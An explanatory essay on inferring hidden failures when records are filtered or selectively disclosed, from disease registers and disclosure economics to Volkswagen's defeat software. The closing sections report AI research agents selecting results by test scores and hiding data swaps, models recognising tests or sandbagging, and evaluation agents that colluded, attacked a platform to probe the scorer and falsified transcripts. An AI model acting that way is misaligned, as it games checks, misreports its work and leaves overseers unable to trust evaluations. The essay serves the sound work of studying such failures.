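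Two records can be dependent even if the people keeping them never see each other's entries. Suppose there are 100 failures, half obvious and half subtle, and each record catches 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each record will contain about 50 failures, with about 34 in both, so the estimated total will be about 74. Disease registers have this problem. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* describes it as likely for whooping cough, because doctors are less likely to test for and report mild cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* identifies another possible source of overlap, since the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the other registers.

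*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that dependence between records can't be tested when there are only two. A third record makes it possible to compare pairs. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three sources of breast cancer cases. The estimated total was 814 from a pathology registry and cases discussed at medical team meetings, 766 from the registry and a screening programme, and 958 from the meetings and the programme. Cases in one of those last two sources were less likely than expected to be in the other. Merging the two and comparing them with the registry gave an estimate of 803.

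A third record does not remove every source of bias. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows that the standard models for several lists can still be seriously biased when one source refers people directly to another, as a drug clinic might. The three pairs of records can also give similar estimates that are all too low, if all three records miss the same subtle failures. The calculation cannot account for failures that leave no trace anywhere.

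### Planted failures

If there is only one record, somebody can test it by staging failures. Suppose a manager stages 20 machine failures and five of them reach the log, along with three real failures from the same period. If real failures reach the log at the same rate as staged ones, which is one in four, there were about 3/0.25 = 12 real failures.

This is the k/p estimate with a measured probability in place of an assumed one. It is also a form of capture-recapture. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* describes the classical method, in which ecologists catch animals, tag them and see how many turn up in a later catch. Here, the staged failures are the tagged animals and the log is the later catch. The log contains eight failures, five of them staged, which implies 20 × 8 / 5 = 32 failures in all. Subtracting the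 20 staged ones leaves 12.

The estimated total number of failures is uncertain for two reasons. With only 20 staged failures, the log's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, which would put the estimate between 6 and 35. If 200 failures were staged and 50 reached the log, the range would narrow to between 9 and 16. But even if the catch rate were known to be exactly 25%, three recorded failures would be consistent with any total from 4 to 32. Staging more failures would not narrow that range, so the log would have to cover a longer period of real failures.

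Planted failures also make it possible to interpret an empty log, which otherwise might mean either that nothing went wrong or that the log doesn't work. With a catch rate of 25%, the log would miss all of ten real failures only about 6% of the time, so an empty log would be fairly good evidence that fewer than ten occurred.

All of this assumes that planted and real failures are equally likely to pass the filter. But people tend to plant obvious failures. If 25% of planted failures are recorded in the log but only 10% of real ones are, the three recorded failures imply about 30 real failures, not 12. The assumption is even less accurate if whatever produces or records the failures can tell which ones are planted. Planting failures also takes staff time, and somebody has to keep a separate list of them so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

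One precaution is to vary how obvious the planted failures are. If the log contains nearly all of the blatant ones and hardly any of the subtle ones, no single catch rate applies to both, and the manager needs to know which kind the real failures resemble. A second record of real failures allows a more direct check of whether the planted ones are realistic. In the earlier example, the log contained 12 of the 24 real failures that staff had reported. If the same log had contained 18 of 20 planted failures, the planted ones must have been too easy to catch.

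## What does a success show when the reporter chooses what to disclose?

Suppose a good product passes a test half the time and a bad one passes a tenth of the time. The company that makes the product wants you to buy it and shows you a passing result. If the company ran one test and would have shown you the result either way, the Bayes factor in favour of a good product is 0.5/0.1, or 5.

Suppose instead that the company could run up to ten tests in private, stop at the first pass and show you only that. A good product would pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^10, or 0.999, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65. The Bayes factor for a pass falls to about 1.5, even though the pass is genuine. If the company showed you no pass, that would be much stronger evidence, favouring a bad product by a factor of more than 350, because only about one good product in 1,000 fails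 all ten tests, compared with about one bad product in three.

If you consider it equally likely that the company ran one test or up to ten, a pass doubles the odds that the product is good. It is also evidence about N. If good and bad products are equally common, a company limited to one test has a pass to report 30% of the time, and a company that can run up to ten has one 82% of the time. A pass therefore raises the probability of the ten-test policy from 50% to 73%.

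A company that chooses its own filter considers how you will read the result, so the likelihoods depend on what you and the company expect of each other. Economists have worked out these expectations in some detail.

### Why hiding a bad result may not help

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now called the *unravelling* argument. Suppose product quality ranges from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and every seller has a certificate stating their product's quality, which they can show or hide but not forge. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

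If every seller hid the certificate, buyers would pay the average, 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then realise that a product without a certificate had quality 1, 2 or 3, and would pay only 2 for it, so sellers of quality 3 would show theirs as well. That would leave qualities 1 and 2, for which buyers would pay 1.5, so sellers of quality 2 would also show theirs. Only sellers of quality 1 would have no reason to show a certificate, so buyers would infer that any product without one had quality 1.

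The same reasoning applies when the number of trials is known. If everyone knows that a company ran ten tests, a reader can count every missing result as a failure. A company with six passes will show all six, and the reader will infer that the other four tests failed, so the company gains nothing from its full control over which results to disclose.

Unravelling depends on readers knowing that there is something to hide. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when the reporter may have no evidence at all. Suppose only half of the sellers have certificates, regardless of quality, and nobody can prove that they lack one. Sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 can hide among the sellers who have none. The average quality of products sold without showing a certificate is about 2.6, so a seller with a certificate for quality 3 prefers to show it, and a seller with one for quality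 2 prefers to hide it. If 90% of sellers had certificates, the average would fall to about 1.7 and only sellers of quality 1 would hide theirs.

A seller may also be able to choose what the certificate measures. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a seller who designs a quality test that only sometimes produces evidence, and who can pretend that it produced none. When the test often fails to produce evidence, the seller chooses a pass/fail test. A reader who sees a pass therefore learns that the product's quality was above some threshold, but not by how much.

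Dye's reporter has at most one piece of evidence. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a reporter who may have many. In their model, a company publicly commits to one test and reports its result, but can then run more tests in private and show only the results it likes. The company knows the maximum number of extra tests it can run, but the reader may not know it.

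If the reader knows the maximum number of tests the company can run, the company can prove that it is hiding nothing. Suppose everyone knows that it can run at most three more tests. It can run three whose results have nothing to do with quality and publish them all, which leaves no capacity for a hidden failure.

This doesn't work when the reader is unsure of the maximum. Suppose the public test leaves the reader 50% confident in the product, which is enough for a small order. The reader would place a larger order if their confidence were above two thirds, and no order if it were below one third. The company could gain by secretly running a conclusive test and revealing the result only if it was good. If the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the company has done this, hearing nothing more lowers their confidence from 50% to 29%, and the company loses the small order even if it has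 run no more tests.

Dai and colleagues prove that, with enough uncertainty of this kind, such a company always does worse than if it could promise not to run hidden tests. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) concludes that, under general conditions, the sender can do as well as with a binding promise, even though the reader again does not know how many experiments are possible. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the definition of equilibrium. The more optimistic result needs only one equilibrium in which the sender does this well, and its definition puts fewer restrictions on what readers may believe after an unexpected disclosure.

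### How many hidden tests are worth running?

Readers who can't see how many tests a company ran can still ask how many would have been worth running for the company. *Disclosure of research results* (Henry, 2009) models a biased sender who decides how much research to do and can report any selection of the results. Although the reader doesn't see how much research was done, the sender reports every result in equilibrium.

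Unravelling happens here too, because the reader can work out how much research was worth doing and treats any shortfall in the report as bad news. But the sender has to do more research than if the reader could watch, which Henry calls "the cost of proving your honesty". If readers expected only five tests, a company could secretly run a sixth and use a pass to replace a failure. Readers allow for this by expecting more tests, so a company that ran only five would seem to be hiding something.

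Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, point out that Henry's result depends on the sender fixing the amount of research in advance. In their model, the sender decides after each result whether to continue. A reader can then predict the sender's plan but not the number of tests, which depends on the results, so unravelling generally fails.

Their set-up is close to the calculation at the start of this section. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each test gives the right answer with probability p. Each test costs the company c, and approval is worth U to the company whether or not the product is good. The company can hide failed tests but can't fabricate passed ones.

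Suppose p is 7/8, so that good products pass a test seven times in eight and bad ones pass once in eight, and suppose one pass is enough for approval. The first test succeeds with probability 1/2, so it is worth running if approval is worth at least twice the cost of a test. If it fails, the chance that the product is good falls to 1/8 and the chance that the next test succeeds falls to 22%, so a second test is worthwhile only if approval is worth at least 4.6 times the cost of a test. Further failures push the chance of a pass down toward 1/8 but never below it, because even a bad product passes that often. If approval is worth at least eight times the cost of a test, the company therefore keeps testing until it gets a pass.

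| Value of approval, in tests | Most tests the company would run | Bayes factor of one reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | None | – |
| 2 to 4.6 | 1 | 7 |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | 2 | 4.2 |
| 7.1 to 7.9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 7.9 to 8 | 4 or more | 2.4 or less |
| 8 or more | No limit | 1 |

The cost of testing therefore limits how many hidden failures a reader should suspect. The reader can take a pass at face value when tests are expensive compared with the prize, but a pass is no evidence when they are cheap, because the company would have kept testing until it passed. Few real cases will fall in the narrow range between 4.6 and 8.

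When tests are cheap, a reader can ask for more passes. Suppose approval is worth as much as 80 tests cost. A bad product needs eight tests on average to get one pass, so even a company that knew its product was bad could collect ten passes and break even. Any requirement of up to ten passes is therefore uninformative. If the reader asks for 11, a company will give up if its first three tests all fail, as they do for 67% of bad products and only 0.2% of good ones. Meeting the requirement then favours a good product by a factor of 3. A reader who assumed that the company ran only the 11 reported tests would calculate a factor of about 2 billion.

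Nearly all the information in those 11 passes comes from the company not giving up early. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that meeting a stricter requirement is more convincing, but one that is too strict deters companies from testing at all. If testing is free, no number of passes can persuade the reader. *The Whole Truth?* finds a similar pattern in a model of drug testing. When each test becomes cheaper, the reader demands more successes, and the expected total cost of testing stays the same.

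The same evidence is also less persuasive when it comes from someone with more at stake. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group can be more convincing than a large firm with identical evidence. They also apply the model to academic journals. Faster computers have made it easier to try another regression, so an editor should want more robustness checks before believing a result. But a journal has limited space, and if the required number of checks doesn't fit, no paper can be convincing. Restricting authors to standard methods may then help, because it makes favourable results harder to find.

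Hidden testing does not always leave readers worse off. In Henry's model, the extra research can benefit society, so forcing senders to disclose all results could do harm. Henry also identifies cases where senders withhold evidence and compulsory disclosure looks better. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment. They find that a sender who experiments in private persuades the reader less often than one who experiments in public, but gives the reader better information. In these models, though, readers know how much the sender stands to gain and draw the correct conclusion from every report.

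### Listening to a one-sided arguer

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) considers the problem from the listener's side. A clever arguer wants to sell you a box that may or may not contain a diamond. He may make only true statements, but he can leave things out. He tells you that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have than empty ones. If you have to update on every true statement, it seems he can make you believe anything, provided the box has enough signs to choose from.

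Yudkowsky argues that you should update on the arguer's choice to mention the stamp as well as on the stamp itself. Since you expected him to find something favourable to mention, the relevant comparison is between how likely he was to make this particular case if the box held a diamond and how likely if it was empty.

Suppose there are ten possible signs, each independently present on 60% of boxes with diamonds and 40% of empty ones. The arguer mentions three. How much should that change your estimate of the chance that the box contains diamonds?

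| How you come to hear of three signs | Bayes factor for a diamond |
|---|---|
| You picked three signs yourself, and all three were present | 3.4 |
| The arguer has time to mention only three, and picks them from those present | 1.2 |
| The arguer would have mentioned every sign that was present | 0.2 |

In the last case, the three signs favor an *empty* box by a factor of about 5, because the other seven must be absent. The Gwern.net essay *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* makes the same point about arguments in general. If someone who wants to convince you has presented their best argument and it is weaker than you expected, you can reasonably become less convinced. This means the backfire effect, in which people respond to opposing arguments by holding their original view more firmly, can be rational, though psychologists usually treat it as irrational.

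Ignoring the arguer completely would also be a mistake. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that making a convincing argument takes work, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources will fail. Felgenhauer and Schulte's model formalizes this condition. An argument is no evidence if the arguer could have made it whether or not its conclusion was true, but it is some evidence if the arguer might have failed to make it for an empty box.

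### Do people notice what is missing?

All of this reasoning requires people to think about results they have not seen. The investors in Koehler and Mercer's experiments mostly did not do this unless something reminded them of the other funds. Laboratory experiments with simpler tasks have found the same.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied sources that choose what to share based on how well it matches their audience's existing beliefs. A substantial fraction of participants formed their beliefs from the visible information alone. For example, suppose someone wants to average the numbers 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, but a source passes on only those above 100. The visible numbers average 130, while the true average is 100. Someone who knew that three numbers were missing, and why, could get much closer to 100 by assuming that each was well below it.

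In an earlier draft, Enke (2017) found that some participants corrected fully for the selection, while many others answered exactly as they would have if nothing had been missing. An average over all participants would suggest a moderate bias that perhaps few of them had.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling directly. In their game, a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, and both earned cash based on their choices. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their earlier guesses.

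The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. In the example with five qualities, if buyers paid 2.5 for a product without a certificate, sellers of quality 1 and 2 would profit from keeping quiet. So unravelling can fail because buyers are too generous, even when they know the seller has evidence. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

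Feedback helps only if it reveals what was left out. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect among participants in an investment game who learned from the outcomes of other people's investments. The neglect did more harm when the other investors were more sophisticated. One likely reason is that skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible outcomes make projects in general look better than they are.

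### Private variants on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating skill from pairwise contests, to turn these votes, called battles, into a score for each language model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had been privately testing several versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

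Outsiders could count the private versions, or *variants*, because they appeared in battles, though under false names. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and used the models' answers about their own identity to link variants to developers. They found ten from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta's all appeared in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

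This count of hidden trials is unusually good because the variants appeared in battles before anyone knew which would do well. It is still a minimum. A variant that took part in one battle in 1,000 throughout the period would probably have appeared in the sample about six times, but one that was on the site for only a day or two could easily be missing from it. The count also excludes versions that a developer discarded before submitting them.

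Felgenhauer and Schulte's model suggests that developers will test many variants here, since each test costs them very little. Volunteers do the judging, and their prompts are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues increased their submissions from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Another test may therefore be worth running for the prompts alone, even if it cannot produce the best score.

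In the paper's summary of its simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raises a score by about 100 points, but in the main text, choosing the best of 20 raises it by only about 50. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.9, so the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants and the second about 27.

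In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The operators reply, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. If those margins are 95% intervals, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit such chance differences by publishing only the higher score.

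Much of the disagreement comes from treating two sources of gain as one. The highest-scoring of many variants owes its lead partly to quality and partly to luck, and new votes gradually remove only the gain from luck. Suppose a developer has 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will average about 45 points above the typical variant's, with about 36 of those points coming from a higher true score and 9 from luck.

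The operators could therefore be right that luck adds only a few points, and Singh and colleagues could be right that private testing gives a developer a large advantage over a rival who submits one model. Whether the 36 points are misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to care how many variants its developer discarded, provided the published version is the one on offer and the voters' taste resembles their own. But a reader judging from the ranking which company makes better models needs to know N. The software developer Simon Willison adds that the unpublished scores would also have been useful evidence of how well each company was doing.

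The operators deny favouring anyone. They say their policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as the site can handle. They also say they had tested nine for Cohere since the start of 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew private testing was available.

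Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The operators have proposed a weaker rule. If a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, they will mark the published model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. While the label was up, readers would know that N was above ten, but not whether it was 11 or 43.

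## What changes when the system under test influences what is recorded?

On Chatbot Arena, developers chose which scores to publish, and the language models had no part in the choice. In other cases the person or machine under test affects the record directly, which can happen without any intent to mislead. Patients who feel worse may stop coming to appointments, a car may run more cleanly in a laboratory than on the road, and an AI agent that runs experiments may also choose which ones go into the paper.

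A system can change a trial's outcome by behaving differently because it is being tested. It can also affect which outcomes are recorded and how many trials take place. Each changes the likelihood differently.

If a machine fails either 1% or 10% of the time in ordinary use, and it has no influence on what is recorded, the probability of 20 recorded results with no failures is 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82 at the lower rate and 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 at the higher rate. Such a record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.7. The table shows how much of that evidence is left under each kind of influence, assuming you know about the influence and allow for it.

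| The machine's influence | Likelihood of a 1% failure rate | Likelihood of a 10% failure rate | Bayes factor for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.12 | 6.7 |
| On outcomes: it fails a tenth as often in tests | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| On recording: no failure reaches the record, and testing continues until there are 20 results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On the number of trials: it can run up to ten batches of 20 and submit the first clean one | Almost 1 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

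A machine may fail less often in tests than in ordinary use. The record can be complete, so that you know N, and every result can be correct, but the results measure only how often the machine fails in tests. If it never failed in tests, even a very long record would be no evidence about ordinary use.

Control over the number of trials is harmless if every result is recorded. Suppose a machine stops at its first failure, and the recorded results are five clean trials and then a failure. With a failure rate of θ, the probability of that sequence is θ(1 − θ)^5, the same as if somebody had decided in advance to run six trials. The batches in the table are misleading only because nobody sees the rejected batches.

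### When an analyst can ignore the filter

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can leave the filter out of the calculation. Galati (2018), in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, reviews the argument, which starts from the full likelihood:

L(θ, ψ) = ∫ f_θ(y) g_ψ(r | y) dy_hidden.

Here y stands for all the outcomes, seen and unseen, and r for which of them were recorded. θ describes the system, for instance its failure rate, and ψ describes the filter. The formula multiplies the probability of each way the hidden outcomes could have turned out by the probability that the filter would then have let through exactly the outcomes it did, and adds up the results.

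Rubin's first condition, *missing at random*, is that the filter's part of this product is the same whatever the hidden outcomes were. The second, *distinct parameters*, is that the filter's properties don't restrict the system's properties. If both hold, g multiplies the likelihood of every θ by the same amount, so the analyst can drop g.

Suppose a log contains 20 clean results from 40 trials. If a coin toss decided whether each result was logged, you can ignore the 20 missing results, and the failure rate that makes the log most probable is zero. If the log instead omits every failure and nothing else, the 20 missing results are all failures, and the rate that makes the same log most probable is 50%.

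A system under test can violate both conditions. If it hides a failure, that result is missing because it is a failure, which violates the first. If less reliable systems also hide more, the filter depends on the reliability the analyst wants to measure, which violates the second. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) points out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a filter that violates them may occasionally be harmless. An analyst would need to know a lot about the filter to be sure, though.

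The record cannot show how the filter depends on the hidden outcomes because, as Galati notes, the data needed to check a model of the filter are the missing data. Measuring the filter on another system does not solve the problem either. A very reliable machine's log may be complete only because there were no failures to omit, so it does not show whether another machine's failures would be recorded. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete data via unmeasured confounding* (2023) describes a more modest approach, which is to repeat the analysis under a range of assumptions about how the filter depends on the hidden outcomes.

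### Patients who leave a trial

Medical researchers call this problem *informative dropout*. In *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout*, Gasparini, Crowther and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 patients, some of whom received an effective treatment. Patients left the study once they had improved beyond a certain point. The true rise in the treated patients' scores was 1 per unit of time, but an analysis of the recorded scores estimated it at 0.64, because the patients who improved most had left.

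It matters whether the record explains why a measurement is missing. *Questioning the kidney-protective effects of tolvaptan* gives the example of doctors who stop measuring kidney function once it passes a safety threshold. An analysis that includes the last recorded value can then treat the later values as missing at random, but not if patients leave because of a change nobody has measured yet.

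In a British trial of a magnesium treatment for severe asthma attacks in children, staff scored each child's asthma from 0 to 9 at intervals over four hours, where lower scores were better. Of the 248 children on magnesium, 63 left early, compared with 37 of the 254 on a placebo. *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes* (Kolamunnage-Dona, Powell and Williamson, 2016) reports that children who left the magnesium group early tended to have low scores, and some had improved enough to go home. Those who left the placebo group early tended to have high scores, and some needed more intensive treatment.

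Among the children who stayed to the end, magnesium lowered the score by 0.086 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. A model that linked each child's chance of leaving to the course of their asthma estimated a reduction of 0.193 points, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.381. Neither estimate reaches the trial's threshold for clinical importance, 0.5 points. The model treated every departure as related to the child's condition, although 61 of the 100 children who left did so for reasons that were probably unrelated to it. Some of the difference between the estimates may come from including the partial records of the children who left.

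The correction can be substantial even when it doesn't change the conclusion. In *Association between surgery with anesthesia and cognitive decline in older adults*, allowing for participants who died or developed dementia made the estimated association 29% larger. But all such corrections depend on assumptions about unseen outcomes. One widely used method rests on the key assumption that an underlying feature of each patient, together with the recorded data, accounts for any connection between the patient's results and their leaving the study. Su, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models*, point out that this assumption can't be verified. Gasparini and colleagues cite work in which different models fitted the same data equally well but gave very different estimates.

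### Twenty clean results

In these examples the analyst knew that people had left. Often an observer only suspects that a system is influencing its record, so the hypotheses have to cover both how often the system fails and whether it hides its failures.

Suppose three possibilities are equally likely. The system is honest and fails 1% of the time, it is honest and fails 10% of the time, or it fails 10% of the time and hides every failure. Testing continues until 20 results are on record, and all of them are clean.

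| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the clean record | Probability after the record | Probability if an independent counter also shows exactly 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails 1% of the time | 0.82 | 42% | 77% |
| Honest, fails 10% of the time | 0.12 | 6% | 11% |
| Fails 10% of the time and hides every failure | 1 | 52% | 11% |

The clean record has raised the probability of concealment from 33% to 52%. Most of the increase comes from the honest system with a 10% failure rate becoming less likely, since it would probably have shown a failure by now. The odds of concealment relative to the honest 1% system have risen only by a factor of 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

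A longer clean record would not restore confidence. The probability of the honest 1% system peaks at 42% after 21 clean results and falls to 27% after 100, when the probability of concealment is 73%.

The counter helps because a system that hides failures must run extra trials to replace them. It needs about 22 trials on average to produce 20 clean results, and has only a 12% chance of doing so in exactly 20. A count of 21 or more would have ruled out both honest hypotheses, since an honest system records every trial.

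*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar effect using a Roman pot made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test gives the right answer 70% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test indicate Britain 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. Five results in a row for Britain raise the probability of a British origin from 50% to about 95%. After 20 in a row, the probability is only about 62%, because an ordinary British pot would almost certainly have produced at least one result for Italy.

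Gunn and colleagues find the same pattern in police line-ups. In their example, if 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. They connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court had to acquit a defendant whom all its judges found guilty.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

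Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the clues the software used, including the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running.

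The laboratory instruments worked correctly, and an inspector could have known exactly how many tests had been run. But a car with the defeat software would pass just as a clean car would, so a pass had a Bayes factor of about 1, and a thousand passes would have been no more informative. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither the manufacturers' required checks on cars already in use nor the EPA's own laboratory checks had indicated a problem.

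For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on five routes in California. In a laboratory, the Volkswagens' emissions of nitrogen oxides were about half the legal limit or less. On the road, one exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20.

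The third car, a BMW, met the limit on every type of route except a hilly one, where it emitted about ten times the limit. If the EPA had used the BMW to estimate how far laboratory results understate emissions in ordinary traffic, and then applied that estimate to the Volkswagens, it would have missed almost all of their excess emissions.

Even a measurement made on a Volkswagen could have gone out of date, because the company later updated the cars' software. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (2016) describes an update that Volkswagen presented to customers as a repair but that, according to an indictment, made the software better at recognising tests. In a 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that employees had used software to make the cars appear to meet emissions standards and had concealed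 this from regulators.

### Research agents that select their own results

Some AI systems can now plan a study, run the experiments and write the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tests two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system runs several versions of an experiment and scores them to decide which to develop or report.

Machine-learning researchers are supposed to choose between versions using training and validation data, and to save separate test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues took five versions of each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same version.

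After the reversal gave the worst version the highest test score, Agent Laboratory chose the version with the best training and validation results 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 did so 31.5% of the time, down from 82%. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst version 49% of the time, though it had never done so before the reversal. This selection happens inside the research program and may not appear in the paper.

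The papers left out more than the number of trials. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues had changed 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively, on the full test data. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the data with a smaller or artificial set, and its papers sometimes did not mention such changes.

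Much of this behaviour showed little sign of strategy. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four datasets on a list regardless of difficulty, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering measures of performance. The systems were still biased toward high test scores, which a check only for intent to deceive would have missed.

Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw in the systems' work. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. It caught 67% of the real cases of selective reporting and wrongly flagged 27% of the others, so a flag multiplied the odds of selective reporting by only about 2.5. Much uncertainty therefore remained even with the logs, although these systems apparently made no attempt to falsify them.

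### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a language model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or used normally. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and only the last changes the outcome of a trial.

The evidence that models recognize tests is strong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier ranked a test prompt above an ordinary one more than 70% of the time. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that the models use the difference.

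*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which changing a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that detecting a test, behaving differently in it and responding to such interventions were only weakly related in open models. It studied behaviour in detail in only one model, so the relationship may be stronger or weaker in others.

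How often a model mentions being in a test is a poor measure of how often it recognizes one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked afterwards and spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0%. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% but spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3%.

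Suppose an evaluator had used Opus 4.5 to estimate how often a model that recognises a test says so. Dividing 11.0 by 12.5 gives 88%, which would imply that Opus 4.6 recognised only about 2.6% of tests. The two measures are not strictly comparable, since asking the question may prompt a model to consider something it had not considered during the test. But the error is large and comes from applying one model's filter to its successor.

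A model might also underperform deliberately, for example on a test of a dangerous ability. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and an able model that tries its best has a 50% chance of solving each one, while a model without the ability has a 1% chance. The probability of scoring zero is then about one in a million for the able model that tries, 0.82 for the model without the ability, and 1 for an able model that deliberately fails every task. A score of zero therefore nearly rules out the first possibility but hardly distinguishes the other two, just as the 20 clean results hardly distinguished concealment from reliability. A high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability, because a model without the ability cannot choose to solve the tasks, though it may find a way to cheat.

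### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents could not have passed legitimately because their tasks were impossible by mistake.

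The agents tried to influence the record of their work as well as the outcome of the evaluation. They looked for ways to change their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The 7% figure is itself filtered, because it includes only the falsified transcripts that METR's reviewers caught. If they caught 70% of them, the true share was 10%, and if they caught half, it was 14%. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to check in full, and warned that these agents were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was also missing from its data.

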